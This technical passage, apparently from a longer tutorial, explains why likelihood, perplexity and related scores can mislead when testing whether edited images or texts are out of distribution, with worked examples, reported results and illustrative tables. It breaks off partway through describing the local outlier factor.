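An example with a single number shows how step 5 works. If x lies between 0 and 1 with density 0.5 + x, the density is 0.6 at x = 0.1 and 1.4 at x = 0.9. Replacing x with a new coordinate z that grows at the rate (0.5 + x)/(1.5 − x) as x increases divides the density by that rate, which gives 1.5 − x. The density is now 1.4 at the point that was x = 0.1 and 0.6 at the point that was x = 0.9. The points and their probabilities are unchanged, but their order by density is reversed. For a picture, changing one of its thousands of coordinates in this way is enough to reverse the order.

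The typicality test also fails, because another change of coordinates spreads the distribution evenly, so that every input has a density of 1 and the test accepts all of them. Knowing the shape of the distribution does not help either, because in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. A flow that turned photographs into a perfect Gaussian could still place an outlier where an ordinary photograph belongs.

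Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with coloured pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black spread over a volume of 1,000. About one in 1,001 is white, with a volume of 1, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, also with a volume of 1. (The paper prints a much smaller share for white, but the densities it reports imply one in 1,001.) Black and white pixels both have a density of about 0.001, so density cannot separate them, although the white ones visibly stand out. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so it counts as the outlier. This part of the example is less persuasive because dark grey is the rarest of the three.

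### Does the right answer depend on coordinates?

Steps 4 and 5 are mathematics, so the argument depends on the invariance principle in step 3. A likelihood ratio satisfies this principle because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. Support and indistinguishability also do not depend on coordinates. Density, typicality and every ordinary distance, including distances between embeddings, violate the principle.

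A score that violates the principle depends on a choice of coordinates, but it can still be useful because that choice may be a good one. Pixel values may not reverse the ranking, even though some other coordinates do.

A tester also has reason to doubt step 1. The classifier under test receives pixels in one fixed format, and scrambling them reversibly would make it useless even though all the information about the cow would be preserved. Whether an input is unlike the training data, in the sense that matters for the classifier's response, therefore depends partly on how the numbers represent the cow. The tester still has to explain why density in pixel space is the right measure, since a classifier may ignore a large change in one place and respond strongly to a small one in another. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that testers should state such assumptions openly, and this conclusion holds even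 if the principle is wrong.

The argument also does not fully explain the experiments, because it concerns continuous inputs, while digital pictures use 256 brightness levels. Each exact picture therefore has a probability, and relabelling the pictures does not change it. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proof does not apply directly to such inputs, although decisions about which inputs to merge, for example by shrinking pictures, have a similar effect. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to separate brightness levels and still gave house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs, so something other than the choice of coordinates must have caused that result.

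The evidence suggests that both inaccurate models and density itself contribute to the failure. When Lu and colleagues retrained networks on one busy picture, some still assigned higher likelihoods to plain pictures, so those networks must be biased. But diffusion models, which generate far better pictures than the models of 2018, have the same fault, so a better fit alone has not removed it.

An experiment with a known distribution could separate the two causes. Researchers could treat a trained flow as the true source of pictures, generate a large training set from it, and train a second model on that set. They would then have both the true density and an estimate for any edited picture. If the true density were low and the estimate high, the failure would come from the second model's error. If both were high, even a perfect model would not have helped. They would need to repeat the experiment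 with other sources, such as software that renders scenes with known probabilities, because a flow may have a built-in bias towards plain pictures.

### The universal critic

A likelihood ratio compares the training distribution with one alternative, and a tester may not know which alternative to choose. Theis's universal critic is an ideal score that covers every alternative a computer could represent:

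U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A high score means x has a much shorter description than expected of a sample from P.

For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, −log₂ P(x) is always 1,000 bits, so sequences differ in score only when they differ in K(x). A program that prints 1,000 heads might take 50 bits, which gives a score of 950, and one that alternates heads and tails would be almost as short. A sequence from a real coin can almost never be described in far fewer than 1,000 bits, so its score is nearly always close to zero.

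*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) defines a critic as any score δ for which the average of 2^δ(x) over samples x from P is at most 1. A genuine sample from P therefore scores k bits or more with probability at most 2^−k. For example, a threshold of 10 bits would falsely flag at most 1 in 1,024 genuine samples on average.

Any lossless compressor provides a critic of this kind. Let L(x) be the length in bits of the compressed file for x. If no compressed file is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^−L(x) over all inputs is at most 1, by Kraft's inequality. With δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − L(x), the average of 2^δ(x) equals this sum, because P(x) cancels. This is the complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues, with P in place of the model's estimate. Theis regards their results as support for the universal critic, since L(x) approximates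 K(x). But the guarantee on false alarms does not fully carry over, because nobody has the exact P for photographs.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a short program that goes through all possible files in order, computes K for each, and prints the first with a complexity above a million bits. This program might be only 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a file that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Running all the short programs does not work either, since some run forever and there is no general way to identify them.

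A compressor gives an upper limit on K, apart from a fixed allowance for the decompression program, so the practical score can miss patterns that the universal critic would catch. A cow with a hard outline may have a fairly short description as "this photograph, with a cow pasted here", but an ordinary image compressor cannot use that description. A tester who has many examples of an editing tool's output can instead train a model on them and use it as the alternative in a ratio. According to Theis, the universal critic is as sensitive as any such ratio, apart from a constant that depends on how complicated the alternative is and matters less when the tester examines many pictures together.

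### Scoring a masked picture against its original

Suppose a tester greys out a 16-by-16-pixel square in a CIFAR-10 picture. The numbers in this table are invented, although the first row follows the previous section's rough calculation for such a mask. In the first row and the last two, a higher number means a more unusual picture.

| Bits | Original | Masked copy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score: −log₂ p(x) | 10,640 | 9,770 | −870 |
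| Compressed size | 13,000 | 10,000 | −3,000 |
| −log₂ p₀(x), background model | 11,400 | 9,900 | −1,500 |
| Complexity-corrected score | −2,360 | −230 | +2,130 |
| Ratio score, log₂ p₀(x) − log₂ p(x) | −760 | −130 | +630 |

By the raw score, the masked copy is more natural than the original. Both corrections reverse this result because the compressor and the background model save more bits on the grey square than the main model does. But if the sharp border were hard to compress and the file shrank by only 500 bits, the corrected score would fall by 370 and the masked copy would again look more natural.

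Comparing an edited picture's score with the original's also matters, because a fixed threshold can miss a large change. Serrà and colleagues suggest treating any picture with a corrected score above zero as OOD. The masked copy, at −230, would pass this test even though its score is 2,130 bits worse than the original's.

Subtracting the original's score removes much of what the two pictures share. In an autoregressive model, the predictions before the first masked pixel are identical and cancel exactly. Later unmasked pixels have the same values but a different context, so their contributions cancel only approximately. In a flow, the mask can affect every term. Subtraction still removes most of the large variation between photographs. Guth and colleagues' density estimates had a standard deviation of about 1.4 bits per pixel across photographs, while the mask changes the raw score by less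 than 0.3 bits per value.

Three things remain in the difference: how complex the new content is compared with the old, how rare the new combination is, and the damage from editing. Their sizes can differ greatly. In the earlier example of a cow moved from grass to sand, replacing grass with sand saved 34,000 bits, the damage at the seam added 9,000, and the rarity of the combination added 6.9. Subtracting the original's bit count cannot remove the effect of the sand, because the original contains no sand.

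A complexity correction removes the effect only to the extent that the compressor's savings match the model's. If their savings on the sand differed by 3%, about 1,000 bits would remain, which is far more than the 6.9 bits for rarity and could hide a faint seam. Unlike the difference between two ratio scores, the difference between two log-densities also still depends on the choice of coordinates.

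Another way to reduce the influence of unedited material is to score only the altered part, given its surroundings. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using a flow that generates speech to look for mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 children. They traced each recording back to noise and counted only the changes in density within one sound, using the rest of the recording as context. They also calculated relative scores, which compare the same sound under different conditions, such as different contexts.

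Making the score relative raised the AUROC for the likelihood only from 0.641 to 0.668. A score based on how directly the flow carries the sound from noise to speech rose from 0.516 to 0.738, but one based on the typical distance from the centre of the Gaussian fell from 0.578 to 0.391, which is worse than guessing. A method based on speech recognition reached 0.915. Isolating the altered part therefore did not solve the likelihood problem here, and a relative score is not always better than the original.

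### Results in 2026

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares several corrections on ten pairs of datasets, using the same type of flow, ResFlow. The table gives the AUROCs for six of the pairs.

| Training set | Outliers | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.851 |
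| Faces | House numbers | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.446 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.702 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.183 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Digits | Clothing | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.087 |

Each correction improves on likelihood for some pairs and does worse than guessing on at least one. The ratio and the complexity correction fail even on clothing, which raw likelihood detects almost perfectly. A tester who doesn't know in advance how the outliers differ from the training data cannot tell which correction to use.

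Kim and Yoon propose adding noise to each picture before scoring it, with stronger noise for pictures whose embeddings are less similar to those of the training pictures. Noise lowers the likelihood, so outliers get worse scores. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.026 to 0.992. When they discarded the pictures and gave the flow only noise, with its strength set in the same way, the AUROC was 0.994. The similarity of the embeddings alone gave 0.995.

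They conclude that entropy largely determines how flows rank inputs and content matters little. The noise experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because any reasonable image model would find strong noise less likely than faint noise. The experiment does show that the flow added nothing useful on this pair. The similarity score had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on all ten pairs, which made it far more consistent than any of the four scores in the table, but it relied on a network pretrained on ImageNet.

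Tests on batches have improved more clearly. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use probabilistic circuits, which build a complex distribution from sums and products of simple ones. These circuits give exact likelihoods for parts of an input as well as for the whole. The test averages many of these partial likelihoods over a batch and compares the averages with the values the circuit predicts.

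They trained circuits on one handwritten digit at a time, in pictures of only 7 by 7 pixels, and used the other digits as outliers. With a single picture, their test detected 42% of outliers, compared with 62% for typicality. With batches of ten, it detected 99.7%, compared with 94% for typicality and 91% for the likelihood of the whole picture. The difference with batches of ten was much larger on tables of data such as census records, where their test detected 72%, compared with 35% for typicality and 28% for likelihood.

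Large batches also reveal errors in the model. All these tests should flag 5% of batches of real, in-distribution inputs. With 1,000 of the small digit pictures, the new test flagged 18% of such batches and typicality flagged 57%. With ordinary pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, which are harder to model, the new test flagged 82%. A tester therefore can't interpret a positive result on 1,000 edited photographs without first knowing how often the test flags 1,000 unedited ones.

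## Perplexity as a score for edited text

Testers who edit text usually report its log-likelihood as perplexity. A language model gives each token, a word or piece of a word, a probability based on the tokens before it. The token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over all n tokens:

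perplexity = exp[(surprisal of token 1 + … + surprisal of token n) / n]

A model that gave 20 tokens an equal chance at every step would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which testers often take to be more natural.

### A one-word edit

Suppose a text of 20 tokens has an average surprisal of 3 nats, which gives a perplexity of 20.1. An edit replaces one word with another that is about 400 times less probable, which adds 6 nats to the total surprisal. The average rises to 3.3 nats and the perplexity to 27.1. The same edit in a text of 200 tokens raises the average only to 3.03 nats and the perplexity to 20.7.

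Film reviews are often longer than that. In the earlier example, replacing "worst" with "wildest" added 4.6 nats, which would raise the perplexity of a 230-token review by 2%.

The perplexities of ordinary texts differ by far more than 2%. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used the language model GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from carefully edited Wikipedia articles. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and longer passages had lower perplexities. A cut-off on the perplexity of the whole text would therefore mostly separate short texts from long ones and rarely catch a bad word in a long review.

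### Whole text, edited span or ratio

Dividing the perplexity of the edited text by that of the original removes most of the variation between texts, but not the effect of length. If the edit leaves the number of tokens n unchanged, the ratio is exp(Δ/n), where Δ is the total change in surprisal. A change of 6 nats therefore gives a ratio of 1.35 in a 20-token text and 1.03 in a 200-token text.

A tester can avoid this dilution by averaging only over the edited words, but this misses errors that raise surprisal later in the text. If an edit turns "The moon emerges" into "The moons emerges", a model that predicts from left to right assigns only slightly higher surprisal to "moons". Most of the increase comes at "emerges", which the edit did not change.

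Average surprisal over a short span also depends on how the model splits words into tokens. Suppose an edit replaces a one-token word, whose surprisal is 4 nats, with a rarer three-token word, whose tokens have surprisals of 8, 1 and 0.5 nats. The total rises by 5.5 nats, but the average over the span falls from 4 to 3.2, because the end of a long word is easy to predict from its beginning.

The total change in surprisal, counted from the first edited token to the end of the text, has neither problem. But it grows with every token an edit adds, so it works best when the edit hardly changes the length. The invented figures in this table show how far perplexity and total surprisal can diverge when the length changes.

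| Version of the text | Total surprisal in nats | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 20.1 |
| One word replaced by a surprising one | 66 | 20 | 27.1 |
| Last ten tokens repeated | 63 | 30 | 8.2 |
| Predictable five-token phrase deleted | 58 | 15 | 47.8 |

By perplexity, the text that repeats itself is the most natural of the four and the one with a harmless deletion is the least.

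### The fluency measure in MiCE

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* uses a before-and-after ratio. MiCE searches for a small edit that changes a classifier's prediction. It hides some of the words that most affect that prediction, and an editor model fills the gaps with words that suit a different label.

To measure the fluency of the edited text, the researchers make one copy of it for each of its tokens and hide a different token in each copy. The language model T5 then predicts each hidden token from the words on both sides. The researchers average the surprisal of the hidden tokens over all copies, do the same for the original text, and divide the edited text's average by the original's. A ratio of 1.0 means that the edit did not change the average surprisal.

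This is a ratio of average surprisals, so it stays closer to 1 than a ratio of perplexities. When the average surprisal rises from 3 to 3.3 nats, the perplexity ratio is 1.35 and the surprisal ratio is 1.10.

MiCE's ratio was 0.981 on film reviews, 0.968 on newsgroup posts and 0.981 on reading-comprehension passages, with edits that changed between 17% and 33% of the words. The paper concludes that the edits "fall in distribution of the original data", but the evidence is weak because most words in each text are unchanged and pull the ratio towards 1.

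Comparing MiCE's edits with human edits gives a better idea of how predictable the new words are. On 76 reviews from the contrast set by Gardner and colleagues, MiCE's edits scored 0.949 and the human edits scored 1.01. MiCE changed about 17.9% of the words in these reviews. If it had replaced words one for one and the other words had stayed equally predictable, the 5.1% overall drop in surprisal would mean that the new words had 28% less surprisal than the ones they replaced. The same rough calculation gives 7% more surprisal for the human editors' words.

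One likely reason is that the editor and the scorer are both versions of T5, so the editor tends to produce words to which the scorer assigns high probability. In a variant of MiCE trained on randomly chosen gaps, the edits changed 26% of the words in film reviews instead of 17%, and the score fell further below 1, to 0.958.

An edit can also contradict the rest of the text and still have a ratio near 1. In one review full of praise, MiCE changed only the rating, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched from positive to negative. The edit showed that the classifier relied heavily on ratings. Few people who praised a film that much would give it 4/10, but the surprisal of one number hardly affects the average.

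### Rare messages and faulty wording

Even a large rise in surprisal has more than one possible cause. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence s as the result of two things, the message m that someone wants to express and whether they express it grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

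The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. Separating the message from g resembles separating intended rarity from accidental damage, since an edit can create a rare message, faulty wording or both.

In this model, a sentence with one error has a probability of roughly P(m) × ε/K, where P(m) is the probability of the message, ε is the chance of making an error, and K is the number of different errors a writer could make at that point. If ε is 1% and K is 100, the error makes the sentence 10,000 times less probable, which adds 9.2 nats to its negative log-probability. Writing an error-free sentence with a message 10,000 times rarer would add the same amount.

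GPT-2 gave the grammatical sentence "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues predicted that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly unless the sentences being compared conveyed the same message. They confirmed this on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. When two sentences did convey the same message, the difference in their log-probabilities correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found them.

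A fixed cut-off is therefore a poor test for faulty wording. A tester can instead compare the edited text with a careful version of the same message. This is better than comparing it with the original text, because minimal edits usually change the message on purpose. If a tool writes "one of the most wildest ever scenes", comparing it with "one of the wildest ever scenes" shows how much the faulty "most" changes the perplexity.

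### A cut-off at the 99th percentile

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh nevertheless used a fixed cut-off, and for the crude edits they wanted to avoid it worked well with one of their two scorers. They were comparing attribution methods, which rank the tokens of an input by their importance to a model's prediction. Their test has three steps:

1. Hide the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest.
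2. Have an editor model fill the gaps with words that suit the label the tested model considered second most likely.
3. If the prediction does not change, hide 20% of the tokens, and so on up to 50%.

The best attribution method is the one that needs the fewest hidden tokens to change the prediction. The researchers trained three editors, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and Pythia with 1.4 and 2.8 billion, to fill gaps in texts with a given label. They compared these editors with four simpler replacements: deleting the tokens, substituting an "unknown word" marker, substituting a mask marker, and blocking the model's attention to the tokens without changing the text.

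The tested models were two versions of Gemma-2B, one fine-tuned for the classification task and one that its developer had trained to follow instructions. Each version also scored the texts used to test it. Its cut-off was the 99th percentile of the negative log-likelihoods it assigned to 200 original texts. The table gives the percentage of edited sentences from film reviews that exceeded the cut-off, averaged over the five amounts of replacement. Gradient norm, erasure and KernelSHAP are attribution methods.

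| Replacement | Instruction-tuned, gradient norm | Instruction-tuned, erasure | Instruction-tuned, KernelSHAP | Fine-tuned, range over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.4–0.9 |
| GPT-J | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 0.7–2.0 |
| Deleting | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 | 0.3–2.3 |
| "Unknown word" marker | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 | 0.6–1.8 |
| Mask marker | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 0.0–0.5 |
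| Blocked attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 | 0.0–0.1 |

With gradient norm, mask markers made 94.8% of the sentences OOD for the instruction-tuned model, compared with 1.4% to 8.3% for the editors' text. About 1% of original sentences should exceed the cut-off, but the cut-off depends on the two or three highest of only 200 values, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%. The Pythia results are within that range, but the GPT-J results are well above it. On news articles, between 4.5% and 7.8% of each editor's text was OOD for the instruction-tuned model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh call the generated text in-distribution, which is fair in comparison with the markers but too generous for some of the editors.

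The deletion row also shows that deleting the tokens KernelSHAP ranked highest produced four times as many OOD sentences as deleting those gradient norm ranked highest. A tester who compared the two methods by deletion might therefore credit KernelSHAP with finding important words when it had only found words whose removal made sentences OOD.

### How the replacement changed the ranking

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the attribution methods separately for each of the seven ways of replacing tokens and measured how well the rankings agreed. For the fine-tuned model, all seven rankings agreed well. For the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the three editors agreed with each other. The four simpler replacements gave rankings that correlated poorly with the editors' rankings and with one another, so the choice of the best attribution method could depend on how the tester replaced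 the tokens.

The researchers think OOD inputs are the likely cause. The three editors might also agree because each adds words that favour the new label, while deletion and markers only remove words. But the methods differed in the same way in the tests of the fine-tuned model, where the rankings agreed, so this difference cannot be the full explanation.

Noise is a more serious alternative explanation, because rankings of methods that perform almost equally well will often disagree by chance. The attribution methods differed less on the instruction-tuned model. With GPT-J as the editor, the best method on film-review sentences had to hide 40.3% of the tokens on average, compared with 44.3% for a random choice. For the fine-tuned model, the figures were 32.2% and 44.3%. On news articles, no method consistently beat a random choice for the instruction-tuned model. Yet the rankings from different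 editors still agreed on the instruction-tuned model, which suggests that the simpler replacements added some distortion of their own.

### Why the two scorers disagreed

The same mask markers made nearly every sentence out of distribution for one version of Gemma and almost none for the other. Either the fine-tuned model really handles such text like ordinary text, or its log-likelihood no longer measures how unusual a text is.

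Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh favour the first explanation. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning made models less sensitive to changes in style, and describe fine-tuned models as more resilient to damaged inputs. The agreement between the seven rankings supports this explanation, since markers that disrupted the model should have changed how the methods ranked on it.

Evidence also supports the second explanation. With gradient norm, the fine-tuned model flagged none of the 1,000 sentences with mask markers, although about ten of 1,000 untouched sentences should exceed the cut-off. Resilience would explain a rate near 1%, but a rate of zero suggests that the markers made the sentences easier to predict. Up to half of the tokens in these sentences were the same marker, and repeated tokens are easy to predict. Fine-tuning for labels may also have made the model worse at predicting text. The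 original sentences would then have high and widely scattered scores, which would set the cut-off too high for damaged text to reach.

Both explanations may be partly right, and other fine-tuned models may be less resilient. Hase and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT, for example, was sensitive to the way they removed words. A tester who gets a low OOD rate from a fine-tuned scorer should therefore check that the scorer flags obviously damaged text, such as sentences with their words in random order, before taking the rate as evidence that the edited text is in distribution.

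The row for blocked attention shows that the score can also reflect the model's state. The sentences in that row were unedited, but the instruction-tuned model still scored most of them above the cut-off because it could not use some of the words when predicting the others. These high scores are useful evidence about the model's state, but a separate scorer with normal attention would not have flagged the sentences.

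### Repetition, length and punctuation

Damage does not always raise perplexity. Wang and colleagues repeated the last few tokens of their Wikipedia passages and scored the results with GPT-2.

| Change | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412.0 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235.4 | 70% |
| Last 5 tokens repeated once | 50.2 | 39% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 35.7 | 2% |
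| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

In the second row, the average perplexity fell even though perplexity rose in most passages. A few short passages with enormous perplexities probably dominate the averages, so the last column is more reliable. Doubling a single token usually raised GPT-2's perplexity, but doubling a five-token phrase raised it in only 39% of passages, and doubling a ten-token phrase almost never did. Once a phrase starts to repeat, the rest of it is easy to predict, and those predictable tokens lower the passage's perplexity.

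This matters because when editing tools fail, they often produce repetitive text. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) changed the internal states of language models to make them write about a chosen topic. Every method they tried produced repetitive text when they applied it too strongly. They had a language model rate the output's coherence separately from its perplexity, and human raters largely agreed with the ratings.

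Small changes that hardly affect a reader can raise perplexity considerably. When Wang and colleagues removed only the last punctuation mark from each passage, the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. (The starting value is lower than in the table because they selected the passages differently.) Perplexity also depends on length. A sentence about the emperor Nero's rulings scored 77.3 and a sentence about his wish for popularity scored 187.9, but the two together scored 60.6. Part of this effect is legitimate, because the first sentence helps to predict the second. But cutting a sentence can therefore make the remaining text look less natural by this measure, even if it reads well.

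Low perplexity also doesn't prove that a text is close to the training examples. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) searched a model's training text for low-perplexity sequences the model had generated, and found no match for many of them. The search may have missed some matches because the model and the search tool split words differently. The paper also found that high-perplexity text was not consistently nonsense.

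Low perplexity also does not guarantee that the model handles a text correctly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a compact Transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model predicts wrongly. Perplexity depends on the average loss per token, so a single error may barely change it. In a 10,000-token text, a wrong prediction that adds 10 nats to the total loss raises perplexity by only 0.1%. The theorem gives no estimate of how often edits produce low-perplexity sequences that the model predicts wrongly.

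### A list of common words that scores like real text

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain why incoherent text can score well. Researchers often evaluate text generators by having a fixed language model score their output. If G is the distribution of the generated texts and R is the scorer, the average score splits into entropy and KL divergence, as it did for images of house numbers:

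average of −log R(x) = H(G) + KL(G ‖ R)

The entropy H(G) is higher when the generated texts are more varied. When researchers test different language models on the same collection of real text, the entropy is constant, so a lower perplexity always means a better fit. But if a generator or an editing tool produces the texts, perplexity can also fall because the texts have become less varied. A generator gets the lowest possible perplexity by always producing the single text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability.

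To show how serious this is, Franca and Tong built generators that had learned no grammar or meaning. One produced the same text every time by listing the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, starting with a comma, "the" and a full stop, and repeating the list until it reached 1,024 tokens.

| Source | Perplexity | Variety of tokens within a text |
|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 |
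| Plaid, a trained text generator | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| List of 400 common tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 |

The last column gives the entropy of the tokens in a single text, which researchers often report to detect repetitive output. The list scores higher than real text because it uses 400 tokens almost equally often.

The list's generator has only one possible output, so its entropy is zero and its whole score of 2.98 nats per token is KL divergence. Real text scores 2.84 nats per token, but much of that is entropy, because people write many different things. The two perplexities are similar even though the list matches the scorer's distribution far worse.

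Repetition probably explains much of the list's success. The 1,024 tokens contain the list about two and a half times, and the scorer can predict the later copies from the first. If those copies add almost nothing to the total loss, the first 400 tokens must average about 7.6 nats each, a perplexity of roughly 2,000. In that case, a tester who scored texts in shorter pieces would have noticed the high perplexity at once.

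The list is an artificial case, but trained generators show a milder form of the problem. Among the trained generators, CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity on web text, at 19.3, but its outputs were unusually similar to each other and it ranked last on measures that compare whole collections of generated and real texts.

An editing tool will rarely produce the same text every time, since it starts from different originals, but it may still fill many gaps with the same few words. When MiCE changed reviews from negative to positive with very small edits, it added words such as "excellent", "amazing" and "enjoy" far more often than they normally occur. Each of these words is natural in a film review and would be easy for a language model to predict. To detect this repetition, a tester has to count the inserted words across the whole set of edits, because the perplexity of each review will look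 normal.

### Rewrites that score better than their originals

Machine-written text can score better than human text even when the machine's text is varied and coherent. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) asked three language models to improve 300 personal stories while preserving their meaning, then computed the perplexity of the results under a small version of GPT-2. The last column of the table gives the average change, in standard deviations, in 13 style features such as contractions and sentence length.

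| Text | Perplexity | Change in style |
|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 22.8 | – |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.4 | 17.7 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7 | 1.29 |
| Rewritten by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | 1.45 |

All three models lowered the perplexity, although they also made the vocabulary more varied. On average, the rewrites had 31% fewer contractions and more than four times as many dashes. A classifier trained on human-written stories could well respond to these changes, whether or not the meaning changed.

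The model that changed the style least caused the largest drop in perplexity, and the one that changed it most caused the smallest, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how far a text has moved from human writing. Flagging only high perplexity would be even less useful, because the rewrites would pass more readily than the originals. A tester should also treat a clear fall in perplexity as a warning, much as the typicality test flags likelihoods that are too high.

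These figures also help interpret MiCE's fluency measure. Using average surprisal instead of perplexity, the ratio of GPT-5.4's rewrites to the originals is about 0.92. MiCE's 0.949 on the 76 reviews is only roughly comparable, because it came from a different scorer and different texts. But if rewriting an entire story moves the ratio by only 0.08, then 0.95 is hardly close to 1 for an edit to 18% of the words.

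Minimal edits leave most of a text unchanged, so they should usually affect perplexity less than a full rewrite does. The risk of a misleading score is greatest when a tester asks a language model to change one detail and the model returns the whole text. The model may have also tidied other sentences, which would lower the perplexity and make the result look like an especially good edit.

### What the scorer must share with the tested model

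Perplexity is useful only if the texts that score high are also the ones on which the tested model behaves erratically. The scorer and the tested model therefore need similar training data. A scorer trained mainly on encyclopedia articles may assign high perplexity to slang in a film review, even though that slang is common in the thousands of reviews used to train a classifier. Such a scorer would flag harmless edits and might miss an edit that made a review sound like an encyclopedia.

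The scoring model and the classifier also need similar training on any special tokens in the edited text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out that models such as BERT are trained to fill in masked tokens, whereas models that predict the next token are normally never trained on text containing mask tokens. GPT-2's perplexity would therefore overstate how far a masked sentence is from BERT's training distribution. A score can also understate this distance if the classifier was trained on mask tokens during pretraining but not during fine-tuning.

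The version of the tested model from before fine-tuning is often a better scorer than the tested model itself. The tested model was trained on all of the relevant text, but the fine-tuned Gemma shows that training a model to do something other than predict text can make it a doubtful scorer. The earlier version was trained on most of the same text and still predicts words well. It was not trained on the fine-tuning texts, but a tester can make up for that by training a copy of it to predict those texts, without their labels.

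The scorer can use a different tokenizer from the tested model, but perplexities from scorers with different tokenizers are not comparable, because perplexity depends on the number of tokens. A text with a total surprisal of 60 nats has a perplexity of 20.1 if one model splits it into 20 tokens and 11.0 if another splits it into 25. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of words or characters instead makes the scores comparable. A different tokenizer can still hide damage, because a misspelling or a stray space may break a common word into unfamiliar pieces for the tested model but leave it almost intact for the scorer.

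Perplexity is a less reliable score when the scorer resembles the editor. MiCE used versions of T5 for both, so its fluency measure partly reflects T5's tendency to assign high probability to text like its own. Using a scorer from another developer reduces this problem but may not remove it. GPT-2 is much older and smaller than the three models that rewrote the personal stories, yet it still gave their prose lower perplexity than the human originals.

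To check whether a scorer suits a particular classifier, a tester can damage some ordinary reviews in ways that leave the sentiment clear, such as doubling words, breaking the grammar or inserting markers, and then compare the rise in surprisal with the change in the classifier's output. If reviews with a larger rise also show larger changes in output, the scorer can help identify edits that are likely to disrupt the classifier. If the two are unrelated, the scorer's perplexity may still describe how unusual the text is for GPT-2 or T5, but it doesn't help the tester judge whether to trust the classifier's response.

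## Embedding distances and classifier-based detectors

Log-likelihood and perplexity add up contributions from every pixel or token, so smooth sand or a repeated phrase can outweigh the damage a tester is looking for. Classifiers discard much of this detail. Their embeddings tend to place two photographs of cows close together even if the grass in one is much busier. Many testers therefore compare an edited input's embedding with those of the training inputs, or check how confidently a classifier labels the input. They usually take the embedding from the penultimate layer, just before the layer that scores the labels.

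### Three distances in two dimensions

Real embeddings often contain a thousand numbers or more, but two are enough to show how the distances work. Suppose a classifier has trained on four photographs of cows, with embeddings at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and four of trucks, with embeddings at (10, 0), (16, 0), (10, 6) and (16, 6). The truck photographs vary more, so their embeddings lie further apart. A tester wants to score an edited cow photograph at (1, 4) and a new, unedited truck photograph at (17, 5).

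The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest training example. If e(x) is the embedding of x, and x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training input, the score is

d_k(x) = ‖e(x) − e(x₍ₖ₎)‖

With k = 2, the edited cow scores 3.16 and the truck scores 5.10. The ordinary truck looks more unusual because all trucks are far from one another. The score measures how sparse the training examples are near an input, and they can be sparse near a genuine photograph.

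The local outlier factor (LOF) compares an input's isolation with that of its neighbours:

1. The reachability distance from x to a neighbour z is the distance between them, or the distance from z to its own k-th nearest neighbour if that is larger.
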